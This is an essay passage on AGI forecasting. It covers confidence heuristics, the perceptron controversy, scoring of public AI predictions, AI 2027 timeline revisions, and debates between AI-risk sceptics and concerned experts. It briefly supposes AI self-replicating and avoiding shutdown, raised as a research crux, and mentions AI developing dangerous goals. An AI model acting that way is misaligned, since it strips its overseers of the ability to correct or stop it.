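Judging speakers by their confidence makes sense if well-informed people usually sound more confident. Suppose half the speakers on a subject are well informed, and 80% of them speak confidently, compared with only 20% of the rest. A confident speaker then has an 80% chance of being well informed. But if rewards lead 70% of the poorly informed speakers to sound confident too, the chance falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%. Confidence is then almost useless as a guide, though listeners may keep relying on it out of habit.

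In experiments, people tend to believe confident speakers. Gary Wells and colleagues (1979) staged a theft in front of witnesses and had 201 mock jurors watch some of them being questioned. The jurors believed mistaken witnesses about as often as accurate ones, and the witnesses' apparent confidence accounted for about half of the variation in whether jurors believed them. In an experiment by Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore (2011), advisers guessed people's weights from photographs and competed to sell their guesses. Buyers preferred the more confident advisers, and the competition made the advisers more overconfident.

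Sunita Sah, Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) found that confident advisers lost credibility when people saw that their advice was inaccurate. When this feedback was missing or expensive, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in paying to see a confident adviser's record. Many AGI forecasts can't be checked for years, so people who hear them lack feedback on their accuracy.

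However, advisers can sound confident without claiming certainty. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) found that people marked down advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't mind advisers who gave a range or a probability. When people had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. When Hassabis gives a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, he expresses doubt without seeming to lack knowledge. The economist Charles Manski similarly argues that unsupported precision in research, which he calls "incredible certitude", has at most a limited use and should not be a general practice.

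The public debate also suggests that the confidence heuristic has limits. Executives have sounded confident about AI for years, but most Americans still expect slower progress than Anthropic's staff do. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed. People can distrust a company's decisions and still believe its forecasts, but they probably find its confidence less persuasive when they know it has a motive. They also hear equally confident people who disagree. Only scoring the forecasts against what happens can show whether any of these speakers' confidence is justified.

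### The first neural networks and their critics

AI researchers have argued like this before. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. A grid of light sensors fed a layer of "association units", each wired to some of the sensors. A final unit multiplied each association unit's signal by a weight, added the results, and output "yes" if the total was above a threshold. Training changed only these weights.

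The US Navy presented the perceptron project, which it funded, to the press in July 1958. In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron judged whether a square was on the left or right of a picture, and was correct 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) explains that the demonstration had shown much less, because the perceptron grouped shapes by how much they overlapped on its grid and so could not have told squares from triangles of similar size in random positions.

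In a 1962 book, Rosenblatt listed fifteen unsolved problems with his machines. But in 1959 he had written that a machine could now have "original ideas", so his certainty seems to have depended on his audience. This complicates the certainty trough, a model that assigns each person a single level of doubt. Marshall Yovits, the Navy official in charge of the funding, later defended the publicity by arguing that a government agency needs press coverage to keep public support.

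Rosenblatt's best-known opponent was Marvin Minsky, who had attended the same high school. Minsky favoured symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules, and other researchers remembered watching his public quarrels with Rosenblatt as entertainment. The dispute also involved boundary-work, the effort to define what counts as legitimate science. Leon Harmon, who had worked on an early computer designed by John von Neumann, was still angry years later about finding a perceptron displayed beside it at the Smithsonian, as if the two were equally important.

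In about 1963, Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert began a detailed study of the perceptron's limits. They wanted to influence funding as well as theory, and Papert later admitted to "some hostility" in the work. Symbolic AI also attracted bold predictions. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would arrive in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. Charles Rosen, whose project the article featured, told Olazaran that the article contained a lot of rubbish but brought his group a lot of notoriety.

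### What Minsky and Papert proved

The best-known result associated with their 1969 book, *Perceptrons*, concerns a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Take two sensors, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The machine should answer "yes" when exactly one is on. If it looks at each sensor separately, it answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold, t. The four cases require:

1. Both off, answer "no": 0 ≤ t
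2. Only the first on, answer "yes": w₁ > t
3. Only the second on, answer "yes": w₂ > t
4. Both on, answer "no": w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. Therefore no choice of weights can satisfy all the conditions, however long the training lasts.

Adding one association unit solves the problem. If the unit switches on only when both sensors are on and has a weight of −2, the total is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. This equals 1 when exactly one sensor is on and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of ½ gives the right answers.

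Minsky and Papert's deeper results were about how many sensors an association unit must be connected to. To determine whether the number of active sensors is odd, a perceptron needs at least one unit connected to every sensor. To determine whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs units connected to more and more sensors as the picture grows. These theorems are correct, and they showed that a perceptron built from small, local detectors could not do some tasks that look simple.

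In the book, Minsky and Papert also suspected, but did not prove, that adding more layers of adjustable weights would be "sterile". Nobody then had a good general method for training such layers. In the 1980s researchers popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Networks with several trained layers then learned XOR and much else, so the suspicion turned out to be wrong, although the theorems still held for the machines Minsky and Papert had defined.

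### How a theorem became a verdict

Later accounts often combined the proof and the judgement. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines the "official history", in which Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks could make no further progress and researchers had to abandon them. Short versions of this history are still common. Senator, for example, writes that the field largely abandoned perceptrons when Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that perceptrons could not compute XOR.

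The dates don't fit that story well. By the mid-1960s, years before the book came out, the main neural-network groups were already in trouble because they could not train networks with several layers. Bernard Widrow's group successfully applied its methods to signal filters and antennas, and moved away from neural networks. Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to working on a robot that used symbolic AI. Many of Minsky's arguments had circulated since the late 1950s. Olazaran therefore treats the book as the final contribution to a crisis that was already well under way.

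Olazaran attributes the official history to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own authority and funding. Once its supporters were in charge, their interpretation of the proof came to seem obvious, and researchers rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. In his thesis, he goes further and argues that technical superiority results from how a controversy ends, so it can't be the cause of that ending. His own evidence makes this hard to accept in full. Researchers left neural networks partly because the machines did not work well enough, and returned partly because new training methods worked.

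The rewritten version is also distorted. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history had cast him in a romantic, fairytale-like story about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. Such a story leaves out Rosenblatt's list of fifteen problems and the years Minsky and Papert themselves spent working on neural networks.

### Where the parallel with LLMs fails

Any comparison between Minsky and someone in the argument about LLMs is flawed in several ways. A supporter of scaling might compare Marcus or LeCun to him and conclude that critics of neural networks always turn out to be wrong.

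Today's critics have no theorem like Minsky and Papert's. LeCun's argument about compounding errors comes closest, but it depends on assumptions that real models violate. Even a valid theorem might not settle the matter, because a result about a transformer that answers without a chain of thought might not apply to the same transformer with a memory and a proof checker. The XOR result likewise stops applying when the perceptron gets one extra unit.

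LLMs are also far more capable than the 1958 perceptron, which could tell left from right. They have millions of paying users and have helped prove famous theorems, so their critics have to argue about what they still lack and can't simply point to how little they do, as Rosenblatt's opponents could.

Funding now comes from many more sources. In the 1960s a few government agencies funded most of this research, so a persuasive attack could threaten the whole field. No book by Marcus could cut off funding for LLM developers, who have large revenues and many investors. The balance of power has also reversed, because LLMs are now the established approach and their critics are the ones looking for support. In that respect LeCun is closer to Rosenblatt than to Minsky, though his $1 billion makes him much better funded than Rosenblatt was.

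Critics of LLMs could therefore use the same history to argue that supporters of a dominant approach may be overconfident and that a neglected approach may return. But neural networks are a biased example. People tell their story because they came back, and few people talk about the approaches that lost their funding and never recovered.

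## What happens when forecasts are scored and opponents debate at length

A forecaster's record is better evidence than their confidence or a comparison with the 1960s. Forecasters can build a record only by naming an event, a deadline and a probability, and few public statements about AGI include all three.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

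Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that someone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. After the Riemann proof, that forecast scored (0.10 − 1)², or 0.81.

One bad score is weak evidence that a forecaster is poor, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten events and one of them happens. The average score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10, or 0.09. Answering 0% every time would have scored worse, at 0.10, and answering 50% every time worse still, at 0.25. Over many forecasts, people therefore do best by stating the probability they believe.

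### Eight public claims

The table has two claims each from Amodei, Musk, Marcus and LeCun. None of the claims includes a numerical probability, so they can't be given Brier scores, but some can still be checked.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, disputed for Anthropic |
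| Amodei, January 2026 | Models "might" do "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work in six to twelve months | January 2027 | Still open, and too vague to score |
| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | December 2025 | Wrong on any ordinary reading |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI "smarter than any human" possibly by the end of 2026, and "no later than next year" | December 2027 | Still open, with no definition |
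| Marcus, March 2022 | "Deep learning is hitting a wall" | None | Too vague to score |
| Marcus, late 2025 | "AGI is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term" | January 2029 | Still open, with no definition |
| LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text is "never gonna learn" that pushing a table moves the object on it | None | Wrong |
| LeCun, 2026 | At best, researchers will be on a good path to human-level AI within five years, but not there | 2031 | Still open |

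When Amodei made his first claim at the Council on Foreign Relations, he didn't say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. It was not true of the industry, and even Google reported that agents wrote only about half of its code in early 2026. Amodei had also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within a year, which no outcome could have contradicted.

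His January 2026 claim has the same weakness. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's autumn investigation found human researchers still in control of Anthropic's development work. That finding counts against "all" but not against "most", and because he said "might", it couldn't refute the claim in either case.

Musk told The New York Times in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In 2024 he expected it to become smarter than any single human in 2025. In March 2026 a leading model scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3's games, which untrained people can play. Musk has since declared that superintelligence has arrived, so he may count his latest forecast as a success. Nobody can show that he is wrong without a definition of the term.

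Marcus's 2022 claim was the title of his essay in Nautilus. If it meant that deep learning would soon stop improving, the release of GPT-4 a year later refuted it. But Marcus also complained in the essay that large models were unreliable and argued for combining them with symbolic methods, and both points have held up better than the title. In late 2025, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* gave a deadline but no definition of AGI. Marcus's list of tasks with Brundage is much easier to score, because it has a threshold and a deadline, the end of 2027.

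LeCun made his first claim on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this fact about tables because no text contained it. Within about a year, models trained only on text were answering such questions correctly. He had argued that text lacked the information, so replying that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding would not defend his claim.

### Fame and accuracy

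Eight hand-picked claims are too few to rank anyone. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

Tetlock also found that "hedgehogs", experts who explained events with one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who drew on many. Hedgehogs make better media guests because their stories are simple. The media may therefore just be selecting people who were already worse forecasters, rather than fame making them worse. Tetlock's experts were not forecasting AI, but the media could easily select AI experts in the same way.

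Most of the famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and those who do rarely update them, according to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026). This makes it hard to check the forecasting records of the people the public hears most often.

### LEAP's forecasts on mathematics

Experts on the LEAP panel gave probabilities in 2025 for a Millennium Prize Problem, and those forecasts can now be scored because Claude has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, thezvi reports.

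The median forecast, a 60% chance by 2040, scores 0.16. The most confident quarter of experts (81% or more) score 0.04 or better, and the least confident quarter (30% or less) score 0.49 or worse.

These scores don't measure timing, which was the bigger surprise. A 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. Even an expert who said 81% may have been thinking of the late 2030s.

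The experts also underestimated progress on the FrontierMath problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives their median forecast for the best score by 2030 as 75%, and only 23% of them expected a score of 90% or more. The public's median was 50%. These forecasts covered the three easier tiers. GPT-6 Astra had already passed 90% on the fourth and hardest tier by September 2026.

However, both questions are about mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest. Someone who expects rapid progress everywhere will score well on them but may score much worse on others. The same experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, and nobody can score that forecast yet.

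### How the AI 2027 forecasts moved

The most closely watched revisions come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors, including Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent.

Many readers of *AI 2027* thought that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2027. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, if 2027 has a 20% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year even though AGI will probably come later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile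 case for speed.

The team uses three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- With a Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- AGI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

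The first four rows of this table come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row comes from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
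| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

These changes are small compared with earlier ones. Between 2018 and the end of 2022, Kokotajlo's median moved earlier, from about 2070 to 2027. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's moved from 2060 to 2031.

In 2025 Lifland moved his date later after correcting errors in the team's model and then building a new one. Kokotajlo said in November that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Wiblin (2026) describes a wider swing in opinion, in which the first reasoning models made short timelines popular early in 2025 and the trend reversed in the second half of the year.

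Then AI progress in programming sped up. Kokotajlo had estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months, but by April 2026 he thought it was doubling every 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

FutureSearch found that everyone in its comparison who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters who see the same news can all revise in the same direction without being in error. But FutureSearch's author also admitted to having a sense of which way the next revision would go, and a forecaster who expects to revise in a particular direction should already have adjusted the current forecast.

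### A calculation and a surprise

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on "uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They assume that uplift minus 1, the extra speed, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's figures were:

1. Uplift is now 2, so the extra speed is 1.
2. An Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20, so an extra speed of 19.
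3. Getting from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings.
4. At 5 months per doubling, that is about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the uplift estimate. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, based on a METR study, would push it back to spring 2030.

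His overall median for an Automated Coder, after weighing several methods, was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance it would come before June 2027 and a 10% chance it would come after October 2070. The team now assumed development would go as fast as technically feasible, so these dates aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

On 10 November the team published its largest revision in more than a year. It relied mainly on METR's estimates that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast and that about 80% of the increase was due to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in August, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

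In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Now all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the change suggests. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The team's own simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50%, and thinks people should have made a large part of this revision months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their pace.

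Whether *AI 2027* is ahead of events or behind them still depends on what is measured. Its team also grades the scenario. In the spring they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of its pace, and in August at 70–90%. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A member of the team replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the prediction. Naam compared the scenario with AI use inside OpenAI, and by that measure it is far too fast.

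### An old forecast in October's news

The January 2026 revision led to several news stories. The Guardian's, which also appeared as Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo had rolled back his timeline for "AI doom". The AI Futures Project identified three errors in this coverage:

- Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
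- Some compared the old mode with a new figure of a different kind, which exaggerated the change.
- Some presented the dates on the project's website as Kokotajlo's, when they came from Lifland's settings.

The project accepted some blame for not displaying its old medians prominently. According to the comments on its clarification, it wrote to each publication, and the only one that replied denied any error.

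Nine months later, on 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeated the news that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The text dated the change to January, but the headline used the present tense.

Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of less than three years rather than seven. Voss's article itself gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, a later milestone. It also quotes a post in which Kokotajlo said progress was "somewhat slower". The post went on to give his forecast as "around 2030", and The Independent had printed both parts.

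Voss also left out the April and August revisions. By October, Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder within about a year, and Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish report of a talk he gave, said he put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%.

Thirty-one days after Voss's article, 凤凰网 reported that a former OpenAI researcher had changed his story and that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive the next year. Someone who read only the two headlines would have thought his forecast had moved from 2034 to 2027 in that time, but 凤凰网's article explained that his previous forecast had been a 50% chance before 2029.

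### Eight weeks of argument

Scoring takes years, so researchers have also tried to get opponents to persuade one another. Even if they all came to agree, a lot of uncertainty would remain. In LEAP's first three surveys, differences between experts explained 51% of the variation in forecasts. The other 49% was the experts' own uncertainty, which agreement wouldn't necessarily reduce.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate a question together. The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

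Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
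| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they heard.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's case well. One reader did notice that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

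The groups disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far exceed people in every field, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven others to extinction.

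Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. One of the top cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap (1.2 of 22.7 points).

To see why a good crux may do so little to narrow a disagreement, suppose a concerned person thinks METR has an 80% chance of finding the dangerous abilities and a sceptic thinks the chance is 20%.

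| | Before | If METR finds them | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person's chance of catastrophe | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Sceptic's chance of catastrophe | 0.12% | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| Gap, in points | 19.9 | 21.5 | 12.0 |

The finding would quadruple the sceptic's estimate but still widen the gap, because the concerned person would also become more worried. Only the opposite finding would bring their estimates closer.

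Readers of the institute's report disagreed about what the failure to converge meant. One argued that a long chain of reasoning that doesn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably wrong. Another replied that anyone predicting something unprecedented needs a longer argument than someone who can appeal to history. The experiment can't settle this, because it will be decades before anyone can score a forecast for 2100. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, presents the study as an exploration of the method's limits.

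The study is less informative about AGI timelines. The two groups almost agreed that powerful AI, defined as exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would arrive by 2100. They could still have disagreed about whether it would come in 2030 or 2090. They clearly disagreed about the aftermath, since their dates for AI taking over from humans were 405 years apart. Someone who dismisses the danger from AI may therefore expect AGI this century as firmly as someone who fears it.

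### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares opposing arguments about AI without requiring the opponents to meet. The study, first released in December 2025 and revised the following September, used language models to break down what guests said about AI in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the points where they first conflicted.

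The analysis covers risks, not timelines. The table compares each type of disagreement's share of these root conflicts with its share of all the premises. The two shares would match if every type of premise caused conflict equally often.

| Source of conflict | Extinction risk: actual | Expected | Jobs: actual | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
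| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

On both subjects the guests disagreed mostly about how things work and what will happen. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop defences, while Yampolskiy thinks one unrecoverable failure would be enough to cause extinction.

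Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check whether the models had classified the conflicts correctly. One host also chose the guests. About 40% of the premises about definitions were unstated, so the models had to infer them, which is a particular problem for AGI because so much depends on how the term is defined.

The result still agrees with the adversarial collaboration, which also found little conflict over values. Koçak and colleagues note that evidence can in principle resolve disagreements about causes and forecasts. The 2023 participants expected this to be slow, since the answers to even their best questions for 2030 would leave most of the gap in place.

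### A list of things both sides accept

In November 2025, two groups known for opposing views on AI tried to list what they agreed on. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen represented *AI 2027*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. The two groups' joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in the magazine Asterisk.

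They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, but that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They thought most existing benchmarks would probably soon become too easy, while AI might continue to fail at some mundane tasks. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They also agreed that nobody had yet found a way to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

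Both groups also supported several of the same policies, which didn't require them to agree on a date. They wanted AI companies to be more transparent, governments to build up their own expertise, and nobody to hand critical systems over to AI. They also wanted governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which a company's AI rapidly improves itself out of public view.

Nobody recorded the authors' forecasts before and after they wrote the statement, so it doesn't measure how far they persuaded each other. Their main disagreement also remained. Kokotajlo's group expects AI that automates AI research to bring enormous changes within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow work of testing and adopting each new use to hold those changes back.

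One statement the opponents agreed on was that strong AGI might not arrive this decade. Kokotajlo and Lifland could easily accept this in November 2025, when their median forecasts for AGI were 2030 and 2035, respectively. A year later they thought it could well arrive before 2028, though the agreed statement would still be true.
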